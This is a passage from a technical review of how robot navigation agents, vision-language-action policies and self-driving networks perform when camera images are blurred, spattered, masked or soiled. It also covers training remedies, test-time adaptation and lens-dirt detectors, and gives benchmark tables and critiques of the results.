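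The agents (the navigation equivalent of policies) learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. Each had a fixed ResNet-18 image encoder trained on ImageNet, and none had trained on corrupted images. The tests applied seven visual corruptions to the agents' colour images in 15 unfamiliar flats. Four of the corruptions, including spatter and defocus, came from ImageNet-C. The other three were low light, a narrower field of view and a cracked lens.

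The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three evaluation runs of about 1,100 episodes each. Spatter and defocus are at severity 5, the strongest level.

| Corruption | PointNav, colour only | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour only | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.2 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Cracked lens | 81.6 | 96.0 | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Defocus | 75.8 | 99.0 | 4.2 | 17.7 |
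| Spatter | 34.6 | 99.3 | 7.8 | 21.4 |

Spatter was already almost as harmful at severity 3, where the colour-only PointNav agent completed 38.4% of episodes, compared with 94.6% under defocus at the same severity. The spatter may be less realistic than the crack, which stayed the same throughout each flat. ImageNet-C's spatter software draws a new random pattern each time it runs, so the blobs changed position from frame to frame unless the researchers fixed the pattern.

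Defocus does more harm than spatter when the same encoder classifies photographs, but less harm when the encoder is used for navigation. ResNet-18 retained 13% of its ImageNet accuracy under defocus and 28% under spatter, while the PointNav agent retained 77% and 35% of its success rate. This is direct evidence that a team cannot use classification scores to decide which corruptions to worry about. A robot can avoid a wall without the fine detail needed to tell dog breeds apart, but it has to detect where the floor is clear.

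### Longer routes and missed stops

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also split the PointNav episodes by the length of the shortest route. The table gives success rates for the colour-only agent.

| Shortest route | Clean | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.28 m | 99.6% | 94.1% | 74.9% |
| 2.29 to 4.39 m | 99.4% | 80.1% | 18.7% |
| 4.40 to 9.61 m | 97.9% | 70.5% | 10.2% |

The constant-risk calculation used earlier for SmolVLA can also test whether longer routes fail more often just because they are longer. If the midpoint of each range is taken as its typical length, extrapolating from the short routes gives an expected result for the agent with a cracked lens of 85% of its clean success on medium routes and 70% on long ones. The measured figures are 81% and 72%, so a constant risk per metre fits well.

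For spatter, the same calculation predicts 43% and 17%, but the agent retained only 19% and 10%. This may be because the position sensor lets a robot reach a nearby goal almost without its camera, by heading straight for it. A longer route is more likely to have a wall or sofa in the way, and the robot then needs its camera.

Corruption also made the successful routes less direct. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of 84% on clean images and 71% under defocus. Under spatter it is 74%, but this overstates the agent's efficiency because most of the routes it still completed were short.

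Under defocus and pixel noise, the agents attempted more moves that failed, typically because they hit something, and on average they were farther from the goal even at their closest point. In ObjectNav they also ended episodes too early or failed to stop when they had reached the object. PointNav agents had much less trouble with stopping, presumably because the position sensor still gave them the distance to the goal.

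To measure how often robots failed by not stopping at the right time, the researchers ended each ObjectNav episode automatically as soon as the object was in range and in view. This raised the success rate by 7.1 percentage points on clean images. With defocus and a movement fault that made the robot veer to one side, the rate rose by 13.9 points, from 4.6% to about 18%. Most of the robots that reached the object in these conditions therefore failed to stop there.

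HAMT, an agent that follows written directions, showed a similar problem in a later test. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) compares it with a reduced version that uses less than half as much computation. Under spatter, the standard agent came within range of the goal in 69.8% of episodes and stopped there in 58.7%. The reduced version came within range almost as often, in 67.0%, but stopped there in only 49.0%. Reducing computation on a small robot could therefore make it worse at recognising that it has arrived, even if it finds its way almost as well.

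### NavTrust's seven agents

RobustNav's agents were small networks, each trained for one task. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer systems, several of which use large pretrained vision-language models.

| Agent | Task | Images it uses |
|---|---|---|
| NaVid and Uni-NaVid | Follow written directions | Colour |
| ETPNav | Follow written directions | Panoramic colour and depth |
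| PSL | Find an object | Colour |
| L3MVN and VLFM | Find an object | Colour and depth |
| WMNav | Find an object | Panoramic colour and depth |

The tests took place in simulated buildings that the agents had not seen in training. The direction-following agents used two datasets, R2R and RxR, whose instructions describe a route through a building. *NavTrust* applies eight corruptions to the colour images, and three are especially relevant to a dirty or badly focused lens:

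- Spatter overlays randomly placed blobs of noise, which hide parts of the scene and imitate scattered light.
- Defocus applies a Gaussian blur whose width varies at random.
- "Foreign object" puts a black disc in the centre of the frame, as a model of something like a smudge on the lens.

Severity runs from 0 to 1. The tests used 0.5 for RxR and the object-finding task, and 0.6 for R2R. These values do not correspond directly to RobustNav's five levels. The black disc is closer to a thick spot of mud than to an ordinary smudge, which would let some light through.

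Defocus, flare and spatter lowered the success rate by about 6 to 7 percentage points on average, and agents that used only colour images lost more than the others. The black disc lowered the success rates of NaVid and Uni-NaVid by about 13 points each on RxR, and that of PSL by about 28. Much of the harm may come from the disc covering the centre of the picture, which usually shows where the robot is going.

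In another test, each frame had a fixed chance of going completely black. NaVid lost 22 points, Uni-NaVid 25 and PSL 27. ETPNav, which also uses depth, lost 15 points, and L3MVN lost none. Across all eight colour corruptions, VLFM kept an average of 94% of its clean success rate, compared with 64% for Uni-NaVid and 62% for NaVid on RxR.

A larger set of episodes supports the finding that defocus is fairly mild for these agents. In *FlowDec*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran NaVid on 1,839 R2R episodes and 3,669 RxR episodes. Defocus lowered its success rate from 41.4% to 33.1% on R2R and from 45.7% to 40.6% on RxR. Simulated fog lowered it much further, to 17.3% and 29.2%. The fog result is relevant to condensation, which also reduces contrast across the whole picture, although its effect does not increase with distance as fog's does.

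Manipulation needs more precision than navigation, which helps explain why defocus stopped π0.5 completely in LIBERO-MOR but only moderately affected NaVid. With the camera from the earlier worked example, the blur circle that covers 3 cm of a mug at 30 cm would cover 30 cm of an object 3 metres away. A doorway would still be visible with that much blur, and NaVid only had to stop within 3 metres of its goal. The comparison is limited because the blur strengths, training methods and tasks all differ.

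### How depth and panoramas help

A depth camera measures the distance to surfaces, so a robot can use it to avoid walls even when its colour image is useless. RobustNav provides the clearest evidence, because it compares agents with the same basic design and training method. With depth, the PointNav agent kept almost all of its success under spatter. The ObjectNav agent benefited less, and its success rate still fell from 35.4% to 21.4%. A robot can use depth to detect an object on a table, but it may need colour and texture to recognise that object as its target.

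The agents in *NavTrust* differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of depth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that VLFM also benefits from its image encoder, which comes from BLIP-2, a vision-language model trained on a wide variety of images. They attribute some of WMNav's resilience to its panoramic view. If a robot makes its panorama by turning a single camera, overlapping images could also fill the gaps left by a stain, but they could not correct for condensation.

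Both benchmarks left the depth images clean when they corrupted the colour images. On many real robots the two sensors sit side by side in one housing, and a splash could easily reach both. *NavTrust* tested corrupted depth separately, and the results were much worse for some agents:

| Agent | Clean depth | Random depth noise | False echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav (RxR) | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
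| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM was the most robust agent to corrupted colour images, but it failed every episode with noisy depth. Jiang and colleagues explain that corrupted distances distort the map of free and blocked floor. Missing depth readings, probably the closest of these tests to mud on a depth sensor, lowered L3MVN's success rate from 50% to 25% and ETPNav's from 56% to 37%. The tests never corrupted colour and depth at the same time, so they don't show how much a depth camera would help a robot after a splash.

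RobustNav also tested Occupancy Anticipation, a map-based agent that won the PointNav contest of the 2020 Habitat Challenge. Without noise in its movements or sensors, the version with depth succeeded in 92.5% of clean episodes and 94.8% of episodes with spatter. Spatter cut the colour-only version's success rate from 88.9% to 47.5% and lengthened its average episode from 241 steps to 728.

Under the contest's conditions, with noisy sensors and movements and no position sensor, the version with depth fell from 65.9% to 41.6% when spatter replaced the usual colour noise. A likely reason is that the agent now had to estimate its own movement from what it saw. If it misjudges a turn, it draws the next wall in the wrong place on its map, even when the depth reading for that wall is accurate.

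### Tests on a lab robot and a simulated humanoid

In *NavTrust*, Jiang and colleagues also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled RealMan robot in a robotics lab. With normal images, both agents reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid, which uses only colour, failed when the images were dark and noisy and when frames went black. Without any of the retraining that the paper also tested, ETPNav reached the goal in both cases but needed 50 and 52 steps.

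These results agree with the simulation, but they are little more than a demonstration. The researchers report a single result for each agent and condition, either a step count or a failure, with no success rate over repeated runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. The tests used dark or missing images and did not include dirt on the lens.

A robot can also succeed with corrupted images because the route hardly requires a camera. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) presents HumiAct, which uses one policy to control a humanoid's walking and object handling. In simulation, it averaged 84% success across five image corruptions on 15 routes, and under strong defocus it followed nearly the same path as with clean images. But the robot started each route facing the goal, with no obstacles in its way and an instruction to walk forward. Vision still helped to correct drift, so the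 result is relevant to walking in a straight line, but it provides little evidence about navigating a cluttered flat with a blurred camera.

### Mud and raindrops on a moving car

Autonomous driving researchers began simulating dirty cameras before RobustNav. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed the ways a car's camera can fail, including dirt, condensation and a broken lens, and fed images showing these failures to a self-driving agent in a simulator. They could not assign credible risk ratings to the failures because they had no reference data for them.

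The strongest outdoor evidence comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), which tested a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat, on a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. A small neural network steered the car from camera images alone, at a fixed speed of 20 km/h. It was trained by behaviour cloning on 150 drives along the same street.

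The researchers tested this network with mud on the windshield and, separately, with raindrops. They also tested a second version, which had trained further on images corrupted by software. Each version made three runs in each condition.

| Condition | Original network | Network also trained on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
| Mud | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
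| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With mud, the original network got 43% to 60% of the way before it steered too sharply or hit an obstacle. With raindrops, it got 35% to 61% of the way. It failed in all six contaminated runs and in none of the three clean ones. If contamination had no effect, the chance that all six failures would fall in the contaminated runs is 1 in 84. The runs may not be fully independent, though, since several could have used the same patch of mud.

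The second network had the same architecture and completed every run, so the dirty images must still have contained enough information to steer by. The original network probably failed because the images were unfamiliar. It also failed all three runs in strong sunlight, which supports this explanation. Training could not help if thicker mud hid the road completely.

The results show that real contamination can make a learned driving policy fail in closed loop on a task it completes reliably with clean glass. They don't show how either network would drive on a new road, because the researchers trained and tested both on the same street, though in different seasons and with different cars parked there.

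Lambertenghi and colleagues also added software corruptions to the live camera images while the original network drove a shorter part of the route. They started at severity 5 and lowered the severity after each failure. The table compares these drives with the average squared steering error on a recorded drive, where the network's output could not affect the next image.

| Software corruption | Error on recorded images | Result on the road |
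|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at severity 5 |
| Splatter | 0.59 | Failed at 5 and 4, completed at 3 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Failed at 5, 4 and 3, completed at 2 |
| Defocus | 0.15 | Completed at severity 5 |

On the recorded images, glass blur caused less than a third as much error as raindrops, but it made the car oversteer on the road. Across the camera corruptions, error on the recorded images had only a moderate rank correlation (0.56) with the failure rate on the road. None of the five worst cases by one measure was among the five worst by the other.

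The original network completed its drive with the strongest software raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The real runs covered the full route, so the harder drive might explain part of the difference. Still, a team that used only the software test would have concluded that this network could handle rain on the glass.

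## Training and network design for corrupted images

The driving tests with real mud and raindrops showed that a policy can sometimes learn to use dirty images. Researchers have tried to achieve the same for robot arms and indoor robots by redesigning part of the network, changing the training images, or adjusting the policy during operation. A high score is weaker evidence of robustness if the training data already contained the test corruptions. A method is also less useful if it makes the robot perform worse on clean images.

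### Where the signal is lost

A VLA's vision encoder divides an image into patches and outputs a list of numbers, called features, for each patch. The projector, usually a small network of two or three layers, converts these features into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model combines the converted features with the instruction, and the action head turns the result into movements. In many VLAs, the encoder stays frozen during robot training to preserve what it learned earlier, so the projector is often the first part that this training can change.

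Fu and colleagues compared the features of clean and corrupted images at successive points in a VLA to find the stage that made it vulnerable to corruption. The features changed substantially at the projector. In their paper, they treat this as evidence that the projector is a significant source of the vulnerability, but on their project page they call the projector the root cause.

The measurement supports only the weaker claim. If the encoder gave identical features for the clean and corrupted images, the projector's outputs would be identical too, so some of the change must come from the encoder. The projector may only make that change visible. Suppose the encoder represents a patch with two numbers, one that is large for every image and one that gives the mug's position. The clean image produces (10, 1) and the blurred image produces (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98, close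 to the maximum of 1. A projector that keeps only the second number outputs 1 and −1, so the similarity drops to −1, even though the error in position was already in the encoder's output.

*Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* (2026) puts its correction inside the frozen encoder. It describes corrupted features that get closer by distance while moving outside the range the rest of the model can use, so feature similarity can be misleading in both directions. The paper studied vision-language models, not robots.

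A more direct test would be to train one small network to predict the mug's position from the encoder's features and another to predict it from the projector's output. If only the first network succeeded, the projector would be losing information about the position.

### StableVLA's filter

StableVLA's projector draws on the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping only the information that a task needs. The aim is to minimise

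I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; S)

Here X is the encoder's output, Z is the projector's output, S is the content relevant to the task, and I measures how much information two quantities share. A larger β favours keeping relevant content over discarding the rest. Fu and colleagues use this expression, with several simplifying assumptions, to derive the form of a filter, and the network does not calculate the expression itself.

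The filter treats X as a table with one row per patch and one column per channel. A channel is one feature measured at every patch, and might respond to edges or to a colour. The software splits the channels into groups and processes each group as follows:

1. Compare the channels by calculating G = (XW)ᵀX, where W is a learned matrix. An entry of G is large when two channels, one of them after mixing by W, are strong in the same patches.
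2. Turn each entry into a gate between 0 and 1 with A = sigmoid(τ · G), where τ is a learned scale.
3. Pass X through a small network to get transformed channels, V.
4. Combine them as VA, so that the gates set how much each transformed channel contributes to each output channel.

A parallel path keeps an ordinary projector, called an MLP, to preserve fine detail. The final output is

Z = MLP(X) + tanh(λ) · Filter(X)

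With λ = 0.3, the filter's output has a weight of about 0.29. For three of the four LIBERO suites, Fu and colleagues also switched off the MLP path at random 30% or 40% of the time during training, which forced the policy to learn to use the filter. They left the path on throughout for LIBERO-Long, where they considered precision more important.

The paper argues that random noise in one channel won't match the pattern of an object in the others, so the noisy channel's gates will be close to zero. But the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the adapter's formula leaves the gate between two unrelated channels half open. The derivation in the appendix includes a learned threshold that could close the gate, but the adapter's formula does not.

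The argument also applies better to noise than to dirt. A stain alters many channels in the same group of patches, so those channels could correlate strongly with one another, as they would for a real object. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the filter to remove a stain.

### What the new projector achieved

Fu and colleagues tested the policies on LIBERO with 18 or 19 corruptions, most of them from ImageNet-C, at severities 3 to 5. They ran 500 episodes per suite in each setting. StableVLA's robot training used mild cropping and colour changes but none of the test corruptions. The table shows the policies' success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites and three severities.

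| Policy | Clean | All corruptions | Defocus | Fog | Spatter | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 97 | 79 | 55 | 88 | 94 | 75 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 76 | 27 | 88 | 96 | 70 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 73 | 51 | 78 | 89 | 66 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96 | 59 | 27 | 55 | 71 | 53 |

The comparison with VLA-Adapter is the closest, because the two policies differ mainly in the projector. Fu and colleagues report on their conference poster that overall success rose from 58.5% to 79.1%, a gain of 20.6 percentage points. The "35.2%" in the paper is the same gain relative to the starting value. Success on clean images did not fall.

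StableVLA's lead over π0.5 is small and comes largely from blurred images. The lead is probably slightly smaller than the table shows, because π0.5 is listed with a success rate of 8.2% on mildly brightened images in LIBERO-Goal but 97% on more strongly brightened ones. If 8.2% is a misprint for 98.2%, π0.5's overall average rises by about 0.4 points. On spatter, the simulated corruption closest to a dirty lens, π0.5 did slightly better than StableVLA.

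In a second benchmark, CALVIN, a robot must complete chains of five subtasks in a simulated environment that was absent from its training data. The score is the average number completed. Under corruption, StableVLA averaged 2.13 and VLA-Adapter 1.96, a much smaller gain than on LIBERO. The results also fit poorly with the noise-removal explanation. Across four kinds of random noise, StableVLA averaged 1.35 and VLA-Adapter 1.37, so the filter did not help. Across four kinds of blur, StableVLA scored 1.36, compared with 0.77 for VLA-Adapter. The new projector may well be useful, but probably for some reason other than removing uncorrelated noise.

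Fu and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the design. One variant used softmax gates, whose weights must add up to one, so a larger weight on one channel leaves less for the others.

| Projector | LIBERO clean | LIBERO corrupted | CALVIN clean | CALVIN corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (VLA-Adapter) | 96.2% | 58.5% | 4.14 | 1.96 |
| Filter alone | 96.3% | 76.0% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
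| Filter and MLP path | 96.6% | 79.1% | 4.17 | 2.13 |
| The same with softmax gates | 89.6% | 62.8% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On LIBERO, the filter alone provided most of the robustness. On CALVIN, removing the MLP path cut the clean score from 4.17 to 1.64, which is consistent with the concern raised in the paper that filtering discards detail needed for precise movement. The filter alone retains 88% of its clean score on CALVIN, against 51% for the full design, but only because its clean score is so low.

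The difference between the softmax and sigmoid versions is less clear than their averages suggest. Much of the gap comes from LIBERO-Spatial, where the softmax version completed only 72% of clean episodes, which could reflect one unsuccessful training run. In LIBERO-Object, the softmax version averaged 83% under corruption and the sigmoid version 82%.

The study also does not include a version with a second ordinary path of the same size, trained with the same random switching. StableVLA went through its own image-and-text training before the robot training, whereas the LIBERO results for VLA-Adapter come from its released checkpoints. The gain therefore can't be credited to the gates alone. StableVLA is one of the few remedies with physical tests. In the oil and plastic-cover trials described earlier, it kept more of its clean success than π0.5 but completed fewer tasks.

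### Training on the corruptions that do the most harm

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, left the network's structure alone and changed its training. Their main experiments used π0, which learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action chunk A¹ with random numbers A⁰:

A^τ = τ · A¹ + (1 − τ) · A⁰

The network v receives this mixture and the camera images o, and learns to predict the difference u = A⁰ − A¹. RobustVLA adds a second term with a corrupted version of the same observation, ω(o):

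L = ‖v(A^τ, o) − u‖² + λ · ‖v(A^τ, ω(o)) − u‖²

In the experiments, λ is 1. Both terms have the same target, so the network learns to give consistent actions with and without the corruption. (RobustVLA also trains against disturbed movements, and changes pixels by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in whatever direction raises the error most.)

The second term is based on the idea that corrupting an image does not change what the robot should do. This is true of a stain, but it can make the right action impossible to work out from the image. If the stain hides the mug completely, the network can reduce its training error only by using other inputs, guessing an average action or memorising where mugs usually are.

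To choose a corruption at each training step, RobustVLA gives every candidate i a score and picks the highest:

scoreᵢ = rᵢ + α · √(ln n / nᵢ)

The first part, rᵢ, is the scaled increase in training error that the corruption causes compared with the clean version of the same example. The second part is a bonus that is larger for corruptions used less often in training. Here n is the number of steps so far, nᵢ is the number that used corruption i, and α is 1. After 100 steps, the bonus is 0.30 for a corruption used 50 times and 0.96 for one used five times. The rarer corruption is used next unless rᵢ is at least 0.66 higher for the common one.

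This rule measures harm by the error on recorded examples. In the driving tests described earlier, error on recorded images was only moderately correlated with failure on the road, so the rule may not always pick the corruption that causes the most failed episodes.

The table gives LIBERO success rates in percent for the six image corruptions. The "Random choice" column shows results for π0 trained on randomly selected perturbations, and the next column shows results for RobustVLA without its selection rule.

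| Images | π0 | Random choice | No selection rule | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| "Motion blur" | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Rotation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Shift | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| Average of the six | 62.6 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 90.0 |

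The average gain over π0 is 27 points, with a loss of half a point on clean images. The selection rule seems to matter a great deal, since removing it lowers performance by 14 points. Training π0 on a random mixture of corrupted images made it worse at handling blur and colour changes, so adding such images does not always help.

These results are weak evidence about unfamiliar corruptions, because the test perturbations largely overlap with those in training. Training on a corruption prepares a model well for that corruption, as it did for the image classifiers of Laugros and colleagues. The test perturbations also omit splashes and stains. The "motion blur" is a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 1 pixel, which falls between the two mildest defocus settings in LIBERO-MOR. π0 already handled this blur well, but OpenVLA had more room to improve, and the same training raised its success from 59.3%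 to 80.9%.

Guo and colleagues also trained policies for a real FR5 arm with an external camera and a wrist camera, using 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Without disturbances, every method succeeded in every trial. The image tests used software to add the simulation's corruptions to the camera images, and did not test physically dirty lenses. The paper's headline gain of 65.6 points combines results for image corruption, disturbed movements, altered scenes and garbled speech, so it does not measure the gain on corrupted images alone.

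### Hiding parts of the picture

Masks look more like lens dirt than pixel noise does. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, trained a policy on images with parts replaced:

T(o) = m · o + (1 − m) · c

The mask m is 1 where the original image o remains and 0 where the replacement c covers it. The thin-layer model of lens dirt has the same form, with m as the share of light that gets through the layer. Half the training examples were left clean, and in the rest the hidden share of the image ranged from none to all of it. The policy was also trained to predict future images, and those target images were left uncovered.

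Training worked better with masks that resembled real objects than with random rectangles. Ding and colleagues tested the robot on 50 simulated two-handed tasks, with 30 episodes each and unfamiliar table and wall textures. Success was 7.6% with ordinary training, 27.4% after training with random rectangles, and 53.4% with masks that had object-like shapes and varied patterns. All of these masks covered one camera's view at a time. Applying the object-like masks at full strength to all three cameras raised success to 58.1%, and raised success in clean conditions from 74.9% to 80.2%. Spreading the single-camera amount of masking over all three cameras gave only 41.2%, so heavily obstructing one view was more useful than lightly obstructing three.

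On a real two-armed robot, average success over four changes in visual conditions rose from 15.3% to 68.0%, in 1,500 trials altogether. The results show that training on images with missing parts made the policy less dependent on the background. But no test images had masks, so the results, like those from Shikada and colleagues' trials with blanked inputs, don't show how well a policy would work with mud on the lens. An obvious next step would be to test the policy with masks that stay in place for whole episodes.

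### Should the corruption last for a whole training episode?

Since a stain normally stays on the lens throughout an episode, it seems natural to train with persistent corruption. For many policies this should make little difference. Behaviour cloning minimises an average error over recorded images:

average of ℓ( π(c(x)), a )

Here x is a recorded image, c a corruption, π the policy, a the recorded action and ℓ the error. If the policy uses only the current image, drawing c once per episode instead of for every frame changes the order of the examples but not the average error, provided each corruption is equally common overall under both methods.

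Whether the corruption changes every frame or stays fixed matters if the policy has a memory. If it changes every frame, a network can learn to fill the gaps in one image from neighbouring frames, which will not work if a stain hides the same patch in all of them. The choice also matters if the robot acts on corrupted images during training, because a lasting error can lead it to different places from a flickering one.

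ETPNav, the navigation agent with colour and depth cameras, has a form of memory because it builds a map as it goes. In *NavTrust*, Jiang and colleagues trained it either with a new corruption drawn for each image (per-frame training) or with one type of corruption kept for the whole route (per-episode training). The table shows success rates on a subset of the R2R routes.

| Test corruption | Per-frame training | Per-episode training |
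|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 52% | 66% |
| Defocus | 51% | 60% |
| Spatter | 59% | 62% |
| Black disc in the centre | 59% | 60% |
| Low light | 62% | 62% |
| Flare | 62% | 60% |
| Low light with noise | 58% | 55% |
| Frames going black | 58% | 52% |
| Average retention | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Per-episode training has the higher average only because of the two kinds of blur. Over the other six corruptions, per-frame training is ahead by about one point. The differences for spatter (three points) and the black disc (one point) are too small to guide a decision, because the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 60% would be about three points with 500 routes per setting and about seven with 100.

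The result for frames going black fits the argument about memory. Good frames usually follow bad ones in that test, so an agent trained on changing corruption should have an advantage, but a six-point gap is weak support. For lasting faults, a result from the depth camera counts against the argument. When parts of the depth image were missing, as they might be with mud on the sensor, success was 51% after per-frame training and 25% after per-episode training.

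A real stain keeps the same shape and position for the entire route, so holding only the type of corruption constant does not quite reproduce it. For a policy with memory, the most relevant comparison would fix the stain's exact pattern in both training and testing, and would repeat the training several times to show how much the results vary by chance.

Jiang and colleagues tried three other changes:

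- Training more often on the corruptions that caused the most failures raised retention to 0.93, and using stronger corruption in per-episode training raised it to 0.94.
- Distillation, in which a student network learns to match the actions and internal features of an already robust teacher, also reached 0.93. It had the best spatter result, at 66%, and the best result with missing depth, also 66%.
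- Adding small trainable modules to the frozen image encoders worked for depth, where retention rose from 0.62 to 0.89, but failed for colour images, where it was only 0.33. Jiang and colleagues blame an incompatibility with the colour encoder.

The training and test corruptions were of the same types, so these figures do not measure protection against new types. They also don't show whether the extra training made the agent worse on clean images. All the retention values for colour images are consistent with dividing by about 65%, ETPNav's clean success rate before the extra training, so a lower clean success rate afterwards would not change them.

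Training on corrupted images shortened ETPNav's route in the small real-robot check described earlier, from 50 steps to 42 in noisy low light and from 52 to 46 when frames went black. The check did not involve dirt.

### Adapting after the image changes

All of these remedies require preparing the policy in advance. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* presents SALT, which changes the policy during the episode without training on corrupted images. SALT uses the unexecuted part of the previous action chunk, which overlaps in time with the next prediction and can be a better plan than one based on a newly corrupted image.

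When the encoder's features change unusually sharply between two predictions, SALT starts adjusting a small set of weights in the action head so that the policy's output for the corrupted image moves closer to the unexecuted actions from its previous plan. The policy then predicts again, and the robot executes the new plan. The next update starts from the adjusted weights and uses what is left of the new plan.

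SALT raised SmolVLA's success rate from 43.9% to 53.2% and GR00T N1.7's from 58.7% to 66.0% across five lasting corruptions that began partway through an episode. Success rates on clean images hardly changed, going from 71.5% to 70.5% for SmolVLA and from 81.5% to 82.0% for GR00T. The largest gain was for SmolVLA under Gaussian blur, from 25% to 43%.

A control experiment suggests that the benefit depends on a training target from before the corruption. When the policy trained on its own current prediction instead of the leftover plan, success was 42.9%, slightly below the unmodified policy. Success was 56.9% when it trained on the actions it would have chosen with a clean image, which a real robot could not know. The leftover plan therefore achieved most of the possible gain from this kind of update.

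In a physical test of SALT on a small SO-101 arm, average task progress rose from 0.51 to 0.62 under disturbances that included switching off the lights and covering a camera. The disturbances began during the task, as a splash on the lens would. A smudge already on the lens when the robot starts causes no sudden change that could trigger the adaptation.

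## Detecting contamination and restoring the image

SALT reacts only to sudden changes, but software can search the images for dirt. The robot then has more options, such as repairing the image or stopping until someone wipes the lens.

### Signs of a dirty lens

Dirt on the glass stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, point out that mud and droplets usually stay still or move slowly, whereas bad weather varies much more from frame to frame. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, built an early detector for vehicle cameras on this cue. It accumulates the differences between video frames to find regions that do not change. A simple version adds up the change in brightness at each pixel:

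D = Σ |Iₜ − Iₜ₋₁|

In the thin-layer model of lens dirt, the scattered light is the same in both frames if the lighting is constant, so it cancels. D therefore equals its clean-lens value multiplied by a, the share of light that gets through. Behind thick mud, D is zero. The single speck of dust in the earlier example lowers D by only 2%, which ordinary differences between parts of the scene would hide.

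A car's own bonnet is also static in the image, so the 2008 method's second step checks whether the region has blurred edges. Dirt on the glass is far out of focus, while most other static objects are sharper.

The gripper's fingers cause a similar problem for a robot's wrist camera because they barely move in the image. Sharpness should still distinguish them from dirt. In the earlier examples, the dimmed rim around a spot of mud was about 11 pixels wide, while an object 10 cm from the lens was blurred by only 2.5 pixels. A fixed camera is harder to check because its background is static, so dirt can be identified by its lack of motion only where the arm or an object passes behind it. Condensation often has no edges in the image, so software would have to compare overall sharpness with an earlier clean picture, but poor focus would cause the same loss of sharpness.

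Disagreement between cameras is another sign of contamination. A robot can calculate from its joint angles where a fingertip should appear in each image. If the fingertip is visible in one view but missing from its expected place in another, something is probably blocking the second view. When the robot does not know an object's position, it cannot tell from a disagreement alone which camera is wrong. Clean cameras may also disagree, because an object such as a cereal box can hide a mug from one camera but not the other.

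### Detectors built for cars

Later detectors learn to recognise dirt from labelled images. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network on images from the four cameras around a car. The network divides each image into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and labels each one as having opaque soiling, transparent soiling, both or neither. It shares its image encoder with the car's object detector, which saves computation.

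The network found about 99% of the soiled tiles (its recall), but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were soiled (its precision), depending on the camera. It often misclassified motion blur as transparent soiling. False alarms matter because they waste water from the car's cleaning system, which has a tank that someone has to refill.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single label for each tile with estimates of the fractions of its area that are clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. In the paper's example, a tile is 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. A detector that reports only the largest class would call this tile clean, although dirt covers more than half of it. With 4 × 4 tiles per image, the typical error in each fraction was about 0.10.

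Das and colleagues also tested ordinary tile labels:

| True class | Labelled clean | Transparent | Semi-transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Transparent | 1% | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-transparent | 1% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Opaque | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The low score for transparent soiling comes almost entirely from confusion between kinds of dirt. In the tile counts behind the table, the network labeled fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean, but it labeled 9% of clean tiles as soiled. With 16 tiles per image, that is an average of 1.4 false alarms per clean image. Clouds and sun glare were common causes. A robot would need a stricter rule before reacting, such as requiring an alarm in the same tile over several frames. That would remove brief false alarms from motion blur, but not those from a lamp that shines into the camera throughout a task.

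These scores may overstate how well the networks handle new kinds of dirt. Both teams took frames from short videos, the second team at half-second intervals, and dried mud looks nearly the same half a second later. Both describe dividing the images so that each set had a similar mix of soiling, but neither mentions keeping all frames of a video in the same set. Das and colleagues suspect that their network partly memorised its data, because varying the training images made its validation scores worse.

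Dirty images are also slow to collect and label. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues generated artificial ones. One network produces new stain shapes by blending the compressed descriptions of two real stains, and another paints dirt inside that shape on a clean picture, so the shape serves as the label. Adding 8,000 generated images to 8,000 real ones raised a detector's accuracy on real dirt from 73.95% to 91.71%, while training on generated images alone worked much worse. The same approach might suit wrist cameras, with a team collecting a few hundred dirty images and generating the rest.

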